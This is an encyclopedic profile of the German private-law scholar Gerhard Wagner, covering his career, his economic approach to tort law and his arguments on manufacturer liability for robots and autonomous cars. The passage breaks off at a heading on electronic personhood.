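# Gerhard Wagner: German private law scholar and writer on liability for AI

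## Who is Gerhard Wagner, and what has Wagner's career been?

Gerhard Wagner (born 1962) is a German legal scholar. Since 2013 he has held the chair of private law, business law and economic analysis of law at Humboldt University Berlin. Economic analysis of law studies how legal rules affect behaviour and total social costs and benefits. Wagner's main field is tort law, the rules on when someone must compensate another for harm outside any contract.

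Wagner has published since 2017 on who should pay when an autonomous machine injures someone. In 2025 he joined the American Law Institute's project group on civil liability for AI, according to *Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, his profile page at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. By then he had worked for more than three decades on older areas of private law, including environmental damage, medical treatment, defective goods, court procedure and arbitration.

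### Fault, strict liability and products

In tort law, fault-based liability requires the injured person to prove intent or a failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability covers harm the defendant caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. Wagner (2012) writes in *Strict Liability*, an entry for an encyclopedia of European private law, that the practical difference arises when an accident happens even though the defendant took due care. If a well-maintained brake line bursts and the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears the loss under a fault rule, because the driver did nothing wrong. Under a strict rule, the person responsible for the car pays.

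In the entry, Wagner also warns against overstating the contrast between fault-based and strict liability. Reasonable care depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so courts demand more precautions for more dangerous activities, which brings fault-based liability closer to strict liability. Strict liability also takes the victim's own carelessness into account. Wagner reports that scholars now tend to speak of a grey area between the two.

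Germany has had strict liability since 1838, when the jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny drafted a Prussian statute that made railway operators pay for damage caused by running trains. The German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) nevertheless made fault the general rule, with an exception for damage done by animals. Strict liability developed in separate statutes for trains, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear plants, environmentally hazardous installations and, later, genetic engineering. German courts, unlike Austrian ones, refuse to extend these statutes by analogy, so a new kind of machine that none of them covers stays under the fault rules in Germany until parliament acts.

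Other countries apply strict liability differently. According to the same entry, English law leaves even road accidents to fault-based liability, while French law makes the custodian of practically any object liable without fault, whether or not the object is dangerous. Wagner attributes these differences to history and political choice. He also notes that even small groups of scholars drafting common European rules could not agree on which activities deserve strict liability.

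Product liability is manufacturers' liability for harm caused by defective products. The term comes from US law (Bruder 2012, *Product Liability*), and it chiefly concerns the original producer, whom an injured person can identify most easily. The drafters of the European directive of 1985 meant this liability to be strict, but in Wagner's reading they moved the question of negligence into the definition of a defect. To decide whether a product's design was unsafe or its warnings inadequate, a court has to ask what a diligent manufacturer would have done. He sees truly strict liability only for manufacturing flaws, where a single unit leaves the factory in bad condition and the maker is liable even if no reasonable care could have prevented it. This distinction matters for software because an error in a program is usually present in every copy.

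### Göttingen, Chicago and two theses

Wagner studied law in Göttingen and Munich and took his doctorate at Göttingen in 1989. Between his two German theses he went to the University of Chicago Law School, which has long been closely associated with the economic analysis of law, and he received a Master of Laws (LL.M.) there in 1995. Both dates come from the *Jahrbuch 2013* (2014) of the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften, Berlin's academy of sciences.

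Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's list of Wagner's publications (*Schriftenverzeichnis*) includes two early monographs but does not identify either as his doctoral thesis. The more likely candidate is *Öffentlich-rechtliche Genehmigung und zivilrechtliche Rechtswidrigkeit* (roughly, public permits and unlawfulness in civil law), which appeared in 1989, the year of his doctorate. Its subject is the relation between public law and civil law, which can conflict. For example, a factory with a valid permit may still harm its neighbours, and a civil court then has to decide whether the permit makes that harm lawful between the factory and its neighbours.

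The other book, *Kollektives Umwelthaftungsrecht auf genossenschaftlicher Grundlage* (1990), deals with collective liability for environmental harm. It came out a year later on behalf of the federal environment ministry, which suggests a commissioned study. It addresses pollution cases in which many firms contribute to the damage and the victim cannot show which firm's emissions caused which harm. Wagner proposed cooperatives of firms, organised by industry and modelled on the bodies that run Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. The cooperatives would pay for damage and also work to prevent it by setting safety standards for their members and monitoring them.

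Wagner completed his habilitation at Göttingen in 1997. A habilitation is a second, usually longer thesis that qualifies a scholar for a professorship, since a doctorate alone has traditionally not been enough for a German law chair. By custom, its subject is at some distance from that of the doctorate. Wagner published his in 1998 as *Prozessverträge – Privatautonomie im Verfahrensrecht*, on agreements about court procedure. Two companies may, for instance, agree in advance which court will hear their disputes, or promise not to appeal. The state pays for the judges and makes the procedural rules, so it is not obvious how far litigants may change those rules by contract. The subtitle means "private autonomy in procedural law", and private autonomy is the principle that people are free to order their own legal affairs.

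The book had readers among practitioners as well as academics. Its publisher, Mohr Siebeck, lists reviews in five legal periodicals, including one for judges and prosecutors. Mohr Siebeck reissued the text unchanged in paperback in 2020.

### The chairs in Bonn and Berlin

Wagner's first teaching posts are the least publicly documented part of his career. EconBiz's *Gerhard Wagner*, an author record based on data from the German National Library, lists him as teaching at Göttingen, Regensburg and Bonn, but gives no dates for Regensburg. He most probably taught there between qualifying in 1997 and taking up the Bonn chair in 1999.

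He stayed in Bonn until 2013. His chair covered German and European private and procedural law, private international law (the rules on which country's law applies to a dispute) and comparative law. He was also executive director of the university's institute of civil procedure and dispute resolution. Much of his reputation in tort law dates from these years. In 2001 he joined Hein Kötz as co-author of the tort law textbook *Deliktsrecht*, which was then in its ninth edition and had reached its fourteenth by 2021. In 2006 he wrote the expert report on the law of damages for the Deutscher Juristentag, the congress at which German lawyers debate law reform. Its topics included punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish the wrongdoer, and harm spread over large numbers of people.

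He also became a commentator, which in codified legal systems means someone who writes section-by-section guides to statutes. These commentaries set out how courts have read each provision, where scholars disagree and which reading the commentator prefers. German judges and advocates consult them daily, and judgments cite them, so commentators can influence the outcome of cases. Wagner's best-known commentary covers the tort provisions of the Civil Code, beginning with section 823 BGB, the main fault-based provision. It has gone through six editions since 2004. He has also written commentaries on contracts for medical treatment and on the European rules that determine which country's courts may hear a civil case.

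Wagner moved to Berlin on 1 April 2013. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Semesterblick Sommer 2013* (2013), the law faculty's newsletter, introduced him as Christian Kirchner's successor and described the purpose of his research in economic terms, as using law to improve the incentives for socially desirable behaviour. It also mentioned his habit of approaching legal problems from both European and US private law.

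Wagner's publications from his years in Berlin include a book on climate change in the courts, articles on companies' liability for human rights violations in their supply chains, and a note arguing that Berlin had no power to enact its rent cap. He co-edits two of the main German-language journals in the field, *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis* and *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*. He has written well over a hundred articles, a small share of them about robots, starting with one in the *Archiv* in 2017.

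### Posts abroad and honours

Wagner has held appointments at five foreign universities. He was a visiting fellow at University College London in 2003, honorary professor at Renmin University in Beijing from 2008 to 2011, and professor of fundamentals of private law at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 2009 to 2014. He returned to Chicago as a visiting professor in 2010–2011 and was a visiting scholar at New York University in 2018. For part of 2010 and 2011 he held titles in Bonn, Rotterdam, Beijing and Chicago at once. A Japanese translation of the tort textbook came out in 2010, and his 2006 report on damages was published in Chinese in Beijing in 2011.

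On 5 November 2013, during his first year in Berlin, Wagner received his most substantial honour, a prize from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities endowed by the Commerzbank foundation. According to the academy's invitation to the ceremony, *Preis der Berlin-Brandenburgischen Akademie der Wissenschaften gestiftet von der Commerzbank-Stiftung* (2013), the award carries 30,000 euros and goes every two years to outstanding work on the foundations of law and the economy. Humboldt's profile calls it the "Prize of the Academy", a name easily confused with the academy's separate *Akademiepreis*, which went to Helmut Cölfen in 2013 for work on crystallisation.

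In its prize citation, the academy credited Wagner with combining *Dogmatik* and law and economics as no other German private law scholar had. *Dogmatik* is the traditional craft of interpreting legal rules and arranging them into a consistent system, and German faculties had tended to keep it apart from law and economics. The academy also counted about 150 articles and noted that he had applied ideas from tort law to neighbouring fields such as medical liability, capital markets and competition law. Prize citations naturally make the strongest case for the winner, but the claim about combining the two approaches is specific enough to check against his work.

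Wagner later became a member of the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften. His university profile does not give the year of his election, but it cannot have been before 2014, because the only Wagner in the academy's *Mitgliederverzeichnis* for that year is Rudolf G. Wagner, a scholar of China. He is also a corresponding member of the North Rhine-Westphalian academy and a member of the European Law Institute. He has been an external member of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law in Hamburg since 2015. From 2015 to 2019 he was president of the Zivilrechtslehrervereinigung, the association of university teachers of private law.

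### Arbitration

Besides tort law, Wagner has remained interested in procedure, the subject of his habilitation. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private tribunal make a binding decision instead of a state court. An arbitration clause is therefore a far-reaching contract about procedure, since it takes the case away from state judges.

Wagner also works as an arbitrator. The legal directory Chambers places him in the third band of its ranking of Germany's most sought-after arbitrators and mentions his long experience on tribunals under national and international rules. The number of his cases and the parties to them are not public, as is usual in commercial arbitration. From 2012 to 2021 he sat on the board of the German Institution of Arbitration (DIS), which administers arbitrations. At Humboldt he founded and directs an English-language LL.M. programme in international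 dispute resolution.

His publications on the subject are mostly practical. In 2008 he and Peter Schlosser published a book on how a German court declares an arbitral award enforceable, which lets the winner collect. A 2022 book, written with three co-authors, covers disputes over company acquisitions before DIS tribunals. His other work looks at dispute resolution more broadly, as a market. It includes "The Dispute Resolution Market", a 2014 article in the *Buffalo Law Review*, and a 2017 book on how well Germany's courts and arbitral tribunals compete with those of other countries.

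In 2015, Wagner and Horst Eidenmüller, then a private law scholar in Munich and Oxford, wrote a handbook on mediation, in which a neutral third person helps the parties reach their own settlement. The two published *Law by Algorithm* in 2021.

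## What is distinctive about Wagner's approach to tort law?

The Berlin academy honoured Wagner for combining close legal interpretation with economics, and this combination is easiest to see in his work on section 823 BGB. The provision has two short paragraphs, and its central term, negligence, leaves judges a great deal of discretion. Wagner draws on a comparison of costs to explain how they should use it.

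### Section 823 BGB, step by step

A claim under paragraph 1 requires an injury to one of the interests it names: life, body, health, freedom, property or "another right". The last item covers rights that hold against everybody, such as a patent, and the courts have added a general right of personality, which protects privacy and reputation. The list does not include purely financial interests, so an investor who loses €10,000 through a stranger's careless remark has no claim under paragraph 1. In *Haftung für Menschenrechtsverletzungen* ("Liability for Human Rights Violations"), a 2016 article, Wagner contrasts this with the French Civil Code, whose general clause covers any damage a person causes through fault. English law has no statutory list, but in his account it sets much the same limits as German law.

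A claimant must show causation in two steps. For example, a cyclist hit by a car must show that the driving caused the broken leg and that the broken leg caused the lost wages. Courts deny liability for a consequence that was wholly improbable or that falls outside the danger the duty was meant to prevent.

The injury must also be unlawful. A direct injury to a listed interest normally is, unless the defendant can show a justification such as self-defence or the victim's consent. Liability then requires fault. Under section 276 BGB, people are negligent if they fail to take the care that ordinary dealings require. This standard is objective, so a novice has to drive as well as a competent driver.

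Paragraph 2 makes a person liable for culpably breaching a statute meant to protect others. It matters most where paragraph 1 gives no claim, because a protective statute can cover purely financial loss. This was important in the diesel scandal, where buyers of cars with illegal emissions software had suffered no injury to body or property but had paid for a car they would not otherwise have bought. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, at first refused them a claim for mere negligence. Lutzi (2026), in *Schadensrecht im Wandel*, a volume on the changing law of damages, describes how the European Court of Justice made such a claim possible again in 2023 by treating the EU's approval rules for cars as protective law.

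The courts developed duties of care (*Verkehrspflichten*) to deal with omissions and indirect injuries, such as when a landlord leaves the steps icy or a firm hands dangerous waste to a contractor who lets it leak. These duties bind anyone who creates or controls a source of danger. The imperial supreme court began developing them in 1902, in a case about a rotten tree on a public road. Breach of a duty of care makes the omission or indirect injury unlawful, and in practice it usually establishes negligence as well. Wagner calls working out these duties the daily bread of the tort courts. His examples range from gritting pavements after snow to a search engine operator's duty to block access to unlawful pages.

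He also discusses two decisions on how far a company's duty of care extends to the operations of another business. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice held a petrochemical company liable for its own carelessness after it gave toxic oil waste to a disposal firm that kept its tanks on a rubbish-filled gravel pit, with no protection against leaks. The company had to choose the contractor carefully, supervise it and intervene when things went wrong, though it did not have to monitor every step. In 1988 the same court held a tour operator liable after a hotel balcony railing came loose and a guest fell. The operator did not own the hotel, but it had promised the guest a successful trip and had failed to check the building.

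### The commentary in the *Münchener Kommentar*

Wagner's commentary on these rules is part of the multi-volume *Münchener Kommentar zum BGB*. He took over the tort part with the fourth edition, and the latest edition of his volume is the ninth (2024). His part covers section 823, most of the tort provisions that follow it, and the Product Liability Act. Other contributors cover the liability of public officials.

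Wagner's commentary is long. In the edition he cited in 2016, the notes on section 823 do not begin to survey duties of care in particular areas of life until marginal number 442. He also takes positions on disputed questions. For instance, he denies that the fundamental rights in Germany's constitution are protective statutes under section 823(2), while Johannes Hager, in the rival Staudinger commentary, appears to hold that they are.

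### How much care is enough?

Neither section 823 nor the definition of negligence specifies how much care is enough. The economic answer goes back largely to the American scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability rules should minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That total consists of the harm itself, the precautions against it, the burden of living with risk, and the administrative cost of courts, lawyers and public agencies.

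In an invented example, a workshop runs a machine that has a 6% chance each year of causing an injury that does €100,000 of harm. One safety measure costs €4,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. A further measure costs €3,000 and removes the remaining risk.

| Choice | Precautions per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| First measure | €4,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
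| Both measures | €7,000 | €0 | €7,000 |

Reasonable care requires the first measure because it costs €4,000 and prevents €5,000 in expected harm. It does not require the further measure, which would cost €3,000 and prevent only €1,000 in expected harm. A workshop that takes only the first measure is therefore not at fault, even if someone gets hurt.

Under fault-based liability the injured person then bears the €100,000. On average, the workshop passes €1,000 a year on to other people, which economists call an externalised cost. Under strict liability the workshop would choose the same precautions, since the first measure is still the cheapest option overall, but it might stop running the machine. If the machine earns €4,500 a year before safety spending, the owner makes €500 a year under a fault rule and keeps running it, although safety spending and accidents together cost €5,000. Under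 strict liability the owner would lose €500 a year and switch it off.

The other two costs can change which rule is best. Most people would pay more than €1,000 to be rid of a 1% chance of losing €100,000, whereas an insurer can spread that risk over thousands of customers. And a rule that produces perfect incentives may still be a bad one if it takes a great many officials to run it.

Where several parties could have prevented an accident, Calabresi's approach is to identify the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the balcony case that was presumably the hotel owner, who could have tightened a few bolts. The tour operator's duty makes economic sense as a second line of defence, because a guest in Germany can hardly inspect a foreign hotel before booking, while an operator that sends hundreds of guests there can. Courts rarely have figures as neat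 as those in the table, so in practice the method helps them organise the arguments but seldom produces a number.

### The dispute over prevention

All of this assumes that tort law exists at least partly to influence conduct. The traditional German view is that damages do justice between two people by making the one who wrongly caused a loss compensate the other, and that the effect on everyone else is irrelevant. Karl Larenz, who wrote a leading textbook on the law of obligations, called the prevention of future harm a "desired by-product" (*erwünschtes Nebenprodukt*) of liability. A judge who follows Larenz may welcome the deterrent effect of damages but may not increase an award to achieve it. The Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 1992, when it dealt with a US award of punitive damages and held that modern German civil law provides only for compensation.

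Wagner's *Prävention und Verhaltenssteuerung durch Privatrecht* (2006) is a 125-page article in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis* on the dispute over whether private law should steer behaviour. Its subtitle describes this as either presumption or a legitimate task. His report to the Juristentag, *Neue Perspektiven im Schadensersatzrecht*, came out the same year.

The lawyers at the congress in Stuttgart were cautious about widening compensation for non-financial harm such as pain or distress. According to the Deutscher Juristentag's *Beschlüsse* (resolutions), they voted 63 to 18 against a general clause that would have done this, but 47 to 36 for wider compensation in particular groups of cases. They also voted 63 to 18 for a "thrift premium", an incentive for victims to forgo expensive repairs, which is essentially an economic idea.

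Wagner replies to those who emphasise compensation that compensation and prevention do not compete. In Lutzi's summary of his chapter in the 2026 volume, Wagner speaks of "prevention through compensation". A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes already has the right incentive to avoid it, so damages need not include a separate punishment, and Wagner does not count punishment among their purposes. The argument is shrewd because it lets him accept the traditional rule of full compensation and then criticise German law for failing to follow it.

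His main complaint is that German courts award too little for non-financial harm, which weakens the incentive to prevent injuries. If courts award only €60,000 for an injury worth €100,000, the invented workshop can skip the first measure and expect to pay €3,600 a year, less than the €4,000 the measure costs. The same happens if courts award the full sum but only six victims in ten sue. In that case, a court would have to award each victim who sues about €167,000 to restore the incentive.

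An award of that size gives the individual victim more than the loss, and the two camps disagree about this. German doctrine bans enrichment, meaning that damages must not leave the victim better off. Wagner objects to treating the ban as an absolute limit, since complete enforcement cannot be achieved, and he considers awards above the loss compatible with existing law in certain cases. He also wants judges to make more use of their power to estimate losses and set flat rates.

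Thomas Lobinger, who writes in the same volume, sees tort law's focus on protecting the individual as one of its strengths. He thinks it is mainly the legislature's job to decide where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. He argues that the Federal Court of Justice misunderstood basic principles of the law of damages in its diesel judgment of June 2023, which set buyers' damages at between 5% and 15% of the purchase price. The court justified the lower limit partly by the need for a noticeable sanction that would change manufacturers' behaviour. If a buyer paid €30,000 and the true loss was €600, strict compensation would be €600, but the court's minimum would be €1,500.

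Opinion has moved towards Wagner's view since 2006. Lutzi reports that hardly anyone now disputes that liability should also prevent harm, at least as a welcome side effect. The economic argument explains only part of this shift. Much of the pressure came from the European Court of Justice, which has long insisted that damages for breaches of EU law be effective and dissuasive. The court cares more about compliance with EU law than about the total cost of accidents.

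### Human rights and supply chains

On 11 September 2012 a fire in a textile factory in Karachi killed 259 workers. The German discount chain KiK bought at least three quarters of the factory's output, and in 2015 four Pakistani claimants sued it in Dortmund. They argued that KiK had done nothing about plainly inadequate fire protection. The court dismissed the case in 2019 because the claims were out of time under Pakistani law.

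Wagner opposed claims of this kind in 2016, although his focus on incentives might suggest he would support them. His first objections were doctrinal. He argued that tort law has protected life, health and property for centuries, so calling a burned worker's claim a "human rights" claim adds nothing. He also argued that section 823(2) cannot fill the remaining gaps, such as child labour that injures nobody's health, because human rights bind states and are too vague to govern conduct between private parties. Schall (2018) disputes that human rights bind only states, arguing that international law grants them directly to individuals and that the restriction to the state is a German peculiarity.

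The larger obstacle for claimants is that tort law makes people responsible for their own conduct and lets them assume that others will take care too. Wagner accepts exceptions like the two court cases on oil waste and the hotel balcony, but neither fits KiK, which had no contract with the workers and had not handed the factory any hazardous material. He warns that a general duty to keep others from doing harm would make everyone liable for everyone else. Weller and Thomale (2017), by contrast, favour holding parent companies liable and would let victims who sue at the parent's seat choose the law of the place where it acted.

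Wagner's policy argument is that lawsuits affect one firm at a time and leave its competitors free to continue. If a single clothing chain has to drop a cheap supplier while its rivals keep ordering, customers move to the rivals and the factory operates as before. He cites the Canadian oil company Talisman, which left Sudan after lawsuits in the United States. Chinese companies took over the business, and conditions may have got worse. He concludes that any solution must treat all competitors in a market alike, and he advises countries against acting alone.

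The weak point is enforcement in the countries where the harm happens. A factory owner is normally the cheapest cost avoider for a fire in the factory, but will take precautions only if the threat of liability is credible. Wagner himself thinks victims in the worst-governed states probably have no effective access to a court. The customer abroad may then be the only party that liability can influence.

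By 2025 Germany and the EU had both imposed supply-chain duties on large companies by statute, and Wagner turned to their enforcement. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2025) he attacked the German model, in which a federal agency with 101 new posts sent companies questionnaires of several hundred questions. He wrote that compliance cost far more than the €43.47 million the government had forecast. He judged that the administrative costs clearly outweighed the benefits to people and the environment in the producing countries, though he did not quantify those benefits.

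He proposed to enforce the duties through liability alone. Courts would deal only with the few cases in which something had gone wrong, with the facts in front of them. Companies would still have costs, but for better working conditions rather than consultants. He granted that independent courts are somewhat unpredictable, but argued that this uncertainty costs much less than supervising every company in advance. He was puzzled that German business feared liability more than bureaucracy.

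The article is largely consistent with his position in 2016, though it looks like a reversal. An EU-wide rule would meet his objection to national solo efforts, and he wanted it to cover harm connected with consumption at home, so it would apply to competitors selling in the same market. He thought the EU could leave the scope of the duties to national law. On his 2016 reading of section 823, however, an importer owes a supplier's workers almost no duties, so German courts would have had little to enforce. In any case, the EU deleted the liability clause from its supply-chain directive in February 2026, as Lutzi notes.

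## How did Wagner come to write about robots, and what did Wagner argue?

Wagner wrote about liability for new technology before he wrote about robots. In a 1999 article in an insurance law journal, he wrote that liability helps to control dangers lawmakers cannot fully foresee when they approve a new technology. He cited that article in 2017 in his first publication on autonomous machines.

### From the *Archiv* to Münster

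In a non-binding resolution on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. It wanted the Commission to consider strict liability and, for the longer term, a legal status called the electronic person (ePerson), under which a robot would itself be liable for harm it causes.

Wagner's article *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* ("Product Liability for Autonomous Systems") appeared in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis* in December of that year. A research institute for law and digital transformation, listed on the pages of Wagner's chair at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, reissued it as a working paper in 2019.

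Near the beginning of the article, Wagner says he wants to show that two other lawyers, Horner and Kaulartz, underestimated how far product liability law could develop. They had written in 2016 that it did not fit autonomous systems. This aim does not explain why he took up the subject. The Parliament's resolution may have led him from defective products to the legal status of robots, but this is only an inference from the dates and the attention he later gave the resolution. His visit to New York University in 2018 came too late to have been the starting point. He relies heavily on Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar who teaches there, but he already did so in the 2017 article.

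On 12 April 2018, Wagner was the first academic speaker after the introductions at a two-day colloquium in Münster. The event had close ties to lawmaking. The University of Münster's programme, *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), lists Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission as one of the three organisers. It also lists Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who had steered the robotics resolution through the European Parliament, on the second day's panel.

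Wagner's talk became the chapter *Robot Liability* (2019) in the conference volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). A German counterpart, "Roboter als Haftungssubjekte?" ("Robots as Liable Parties?"), came out the same year. It opens a collection edited by Faust and Schäfer, *Zivilrechtliche und rechtsökonomische Probleme des Internet und der künstlichen Intelligenz*, from a symposium on the economic analysis of law, and the economist Tim Friehe replies to it there. In November 2019 the *Fordham Law Review* published a third version for American readers, Wagner's *Robot, Inc.*

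### Control moves to the manufacturer

"Robot Liability" starts from the question of who controls a machine. The driver of an ordinary car decides when to brake, so traffic law concentrates on drivers and on keepers, the people who run a car at their own expense. In an autonomous car an algorithm decides, and every car in the fleet runs the same one. Wagner wrote in his August 2018 summary for the Oxford Law Blogs, *Robot Liability*, that the manufacturer determines how the product behaves, so responsibility for damage must move to the manufacturer too. The manufacturer is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and may be the only one able to prevent them at all.

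Wagner expected that if software replaced drivers, accidents and liability would both decline, but a larger share of the remaining cost would fall under product liability. This would change the balance between two kinds of insurance. In 2017 he cited US figures attributing 94% of road accidents at least partly to human error, and German figures attributing about 66% of accidents with injuries to driver misconduct. Defective vehicles reportedly played a part in fewer than 1% of accidents.

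The argument depends on the machine being a closed system, meaning that the hardware and software are sold together and the user cannot alter the safety functions. The manufacturer of a closed system also keeps some control over it after the sale. German courts have generally let hardware manufacturers meet their duty by warning owners about dangers discovered later. Wagner thinks a warning is not enough for software, because an update costs far less than recalling a car. As long as a manufacturer keeps improving a product line, it should offer the improved program free to existing owners. An owner who refuses the update bears the risk.

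Users remain liable for carelessness, such as misusing a robot or neglecting its maintenance. Wagner considers this fault-based liability sufficient while products stay closed, because strict liability would make users pay for accidents that only the manufacturer can prevent.

### Products and defects under the 1985 directive

Whether the manufacturer is liable depends on the European directive of 1985, which the EU replaced in 2024. The German statute implementing the 1985 directive defines a product as electricity or any movable thing, including one built into something else. A program installed in a car or a care robot poses no problem, since the finished machine is a movable thing. Care software that a robot's owner downloads from another company is harder to classify, because lawyers had tended to treat the disc carrying a program as the product, and a download has no disc.

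The second requirement is that the injured person prove the product was defective, meaning that it did not offer the safety people were entitled to expect when the manufacturer put it on the market. A better model released later does not make the older one defective. The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the time.

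Wagner finds the directive's reference to expectations empty. After an accident, everyone expects that it should not have happened, and the directive protects only legitimate expectations, without defining them. For design defects, which are safety flaws in a product's plan and so affect every unit, he prefers the American risk-utility test. A court asks whether the manufacturer could have chosen another design whose gain in safety exceeded its extra cost. For example, if a firm sells 100,000 cars without a sensor that costs €50 per car, including it would have cost €5 million. The design is defective if the sensor would have prevented €6 million of harm, but not if it would have prevented only €4 million.

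The Federal Court of Justice accepted this test in principle in a case about airbags. The test compares costs in much the same way as negligence does, so an accident alone does not prove a defect. Wagner disagrees with Herbert Zech, another speaker at Münster, who had described autonomous robots as inherently defective. Wagner also requires only reasonable protection against hacking, and rejects the view that any gap in a car's defences makes the car defective. A product that complies with official safety rules can still be defective, because courts treat those rules as a minimum.

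### Why compare fleets?

Some German authors, among them Georg Borges, proposed comparing the machine with a careful human driver. An autonomous car would then be defective if it missed an obstacle that such a driver would have seen. Wagner objects that the manufacturer equips a whole fleet with a learning algorithm, which improves with experience from all the cars, and never decides how to handle a particular obstacle. The algorithm will prevent many accidents that human drivers cause, but it will also cause some that they would have avoided. A court that considers only the accidents a human would have avoided will find the system defective even though it saves lives overall.

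Wagner still uses the human driver as a benchmark when a manufacturer first brings the technology to market. At that point, the fleet as a whole must cause less harm than careful human drivers would, counting the number and severity of accidents. Geistfeld goes further and requires autonomous cars to be at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Wagner explains this figure with an example in which human drivers cause ten accidents in a given period and autonomous cars cause five. Further testing could prevent at most the remaining five, but during the delay human drivers would cause five more accidents than the autonomous cars would have. He concludes that German law should not require autonomous cars to reduce accident costs by more than half.

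The calculation assumes that the delay and the benefit of further testing last equally long. If manufacturers can send later improvements to cars already on the road, waiting makes little sense once the cars are even slightly safer than human drivers. If they cannot, a short delay may be worthwhile well beyond the halfway mark, because the safer cars will be in use for years.

Once a fleet has passed the entry test, Wagner follows Geistfeld in judging the system as a whole. He asks whether a carefully developed algorithm would have prevented the accident. The answer is fairly easy when the software has an identifiable weakness, such as trouble with oncoming light. The design is defective if the manufacturer could have foreseen the problem and corrected it at reasonable cost without making the car less safe in other respects. Often, though, nobody will find a faulty line of code. A learning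 system has no separate rule for the situation that led to the crash, so a programmer cannot change the car's response to it without unpredictably changing how the car behaves in other situations.

A court would then have to compare overall accident rates. Suppose careful human drivers would cause 30 accidents per 100 million km, and three autonomous fleets, whose accidents are equally severe, cause 8, 10 and 12. The table shows how many accidents each manufacturer would pay for under different rules.

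| Rule | Fleet with 8 accidents | Fleet with 10 accidents | Fleet with 12 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective if worse than the best fleet | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Defective if worse than the average fleet | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Liable only for accidents above the best fleet's rate | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strict liability | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Under the first rule, the leader causes eight accidents and pays for none, while the second manufacturer causes ten and pays for all of them. Yet all three manufacturers have made the roads far safer. Because fleets improve through use, the first company to enter the market also has a head start that later competitors may never make up, and liability costs would make it even harder for them to catch up. If the standard is the average instead, the second manufacturer pays nothing, but the third still faces the same sudden jump in liability.

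Charging only for the extra accidents fits the ordinary rules on causation better, but no court can tell which two of the second fleet's ten accidents the best algorithm would have avoided. A court could only award every victim of the second fleet 20% of their loss, and every victim of the third fleet a third. Wagner calls this an unacceptable way to compensate injured people.

Geistfeld proposes that a manufacturer whose cars have met the safety threshold disclose the expected insurance premium, which would show buyers the remaining risk in euros or dollars. Wagner likes the idea because a cheap car with high accident costs would no longer look like a bargain. But he notes that a liability premium reflects harm to other people and leaves out injuries to the car's occupants.

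By the summer of 2019, Wagner had concluded that judges would find the fleet test difficult to apply or would reach dysfunctional results. He said so in *Wer trägt die Verantwortung?* (2019), his slides for a German Ethics Council talk on robots in nursing care. In "Robot Liability" he considers strict liability for manufacturers as a possible response to the problems of proof. In the invented example, strict liability would make each manufacturer pay for its own accidents, so courts would not need to rank algorithms.

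### Life against life

Wagner also applies the fleet perspective to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry reported on automated driving. It rejected weighing one life against another but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Wagner found its guidelines unclear, if not contradictory.

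Wagner thinks the manufacturer of a self-driving car cannot avoid weighing lives, because any program distributes chances of survival among people who may later be in an accident. He argues that the program should minimise deaths. He thinks people would agree to that rule in advance if they did not know whether they would be passengers, cyclists or pedestrians. The criminal lawyer Armin Engländer concluded instead that the car must stay on its existing course. Wagner calls that rule absurd because it could require a car to kill many people to spare one. He also regards these cases as a distraction from ordinary accidents, which will account for nearly all claims.

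### Keepers, insurers and recourse

Victims of road accidents in Germany rarely need to prove a defect. The keeper of a car is strictly liable for injuries and property damage its operation causes, whether a person or software is driving. Compulsory insurance covers the claim, and a fund pays if the car has no insurance or the driver has fled. Wagner wants to keep this system for autonomous cars. He writes that a pedestrian would be foolish to sue a manufacturer and argue about algorithms when the keeper's insurer has to pay anyway.

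After paying, the insurer takes over the victim's claim against the manufacturer. The two sides' insurers can estimate what a lawsuit would be worth and settle, or agree in advance to split whole classes of claims at a flat rate. German insurers have used such agreements for decades. Partial liability also becomes workable, because the pedestrian has already received full compensation. If each accident in the invented example costs €100,000, the second fleet's manufacturer would refund €200,000 of the €1 million the insurers had paid.

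Lennart Lutz, a lawyer, had proposed limiting manufacturers' liability because he feared a flood of lawsuits and higher car prices. Wagner replied that car keepers ultimately bear the cost either way, through the insurance premium or the purchase price. He argued that the important issue was prevention, and that a manufacturer immune from liability would have less reason to make its software safe. Concern for its reputation would help, but he did not think it would be enough.

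Wagner concedes that including average accident costs in the purchase price makes people who drive little subsidise those who drive a lot, and gives nobody a reason to drive less. He proposes car sharing as a remedy, with a subsidiary of the manufacturer as keeper and a charge for each trip. Sharing weakens a human driver's incentive to take care, but this does not matter when the passenger does not steer.

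This system is in some tension with "Robot Liability", where Wagner opposes strict liability for users of robots in general because recourse against the manufacturer would waste money on administration. The same objection applies to cars. The difference is probably that cars already have an insurance system that handles accidents routinely, whereas lawmakers would have to create one for vacuum cleaners and care robots.

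### The case against the ePerson

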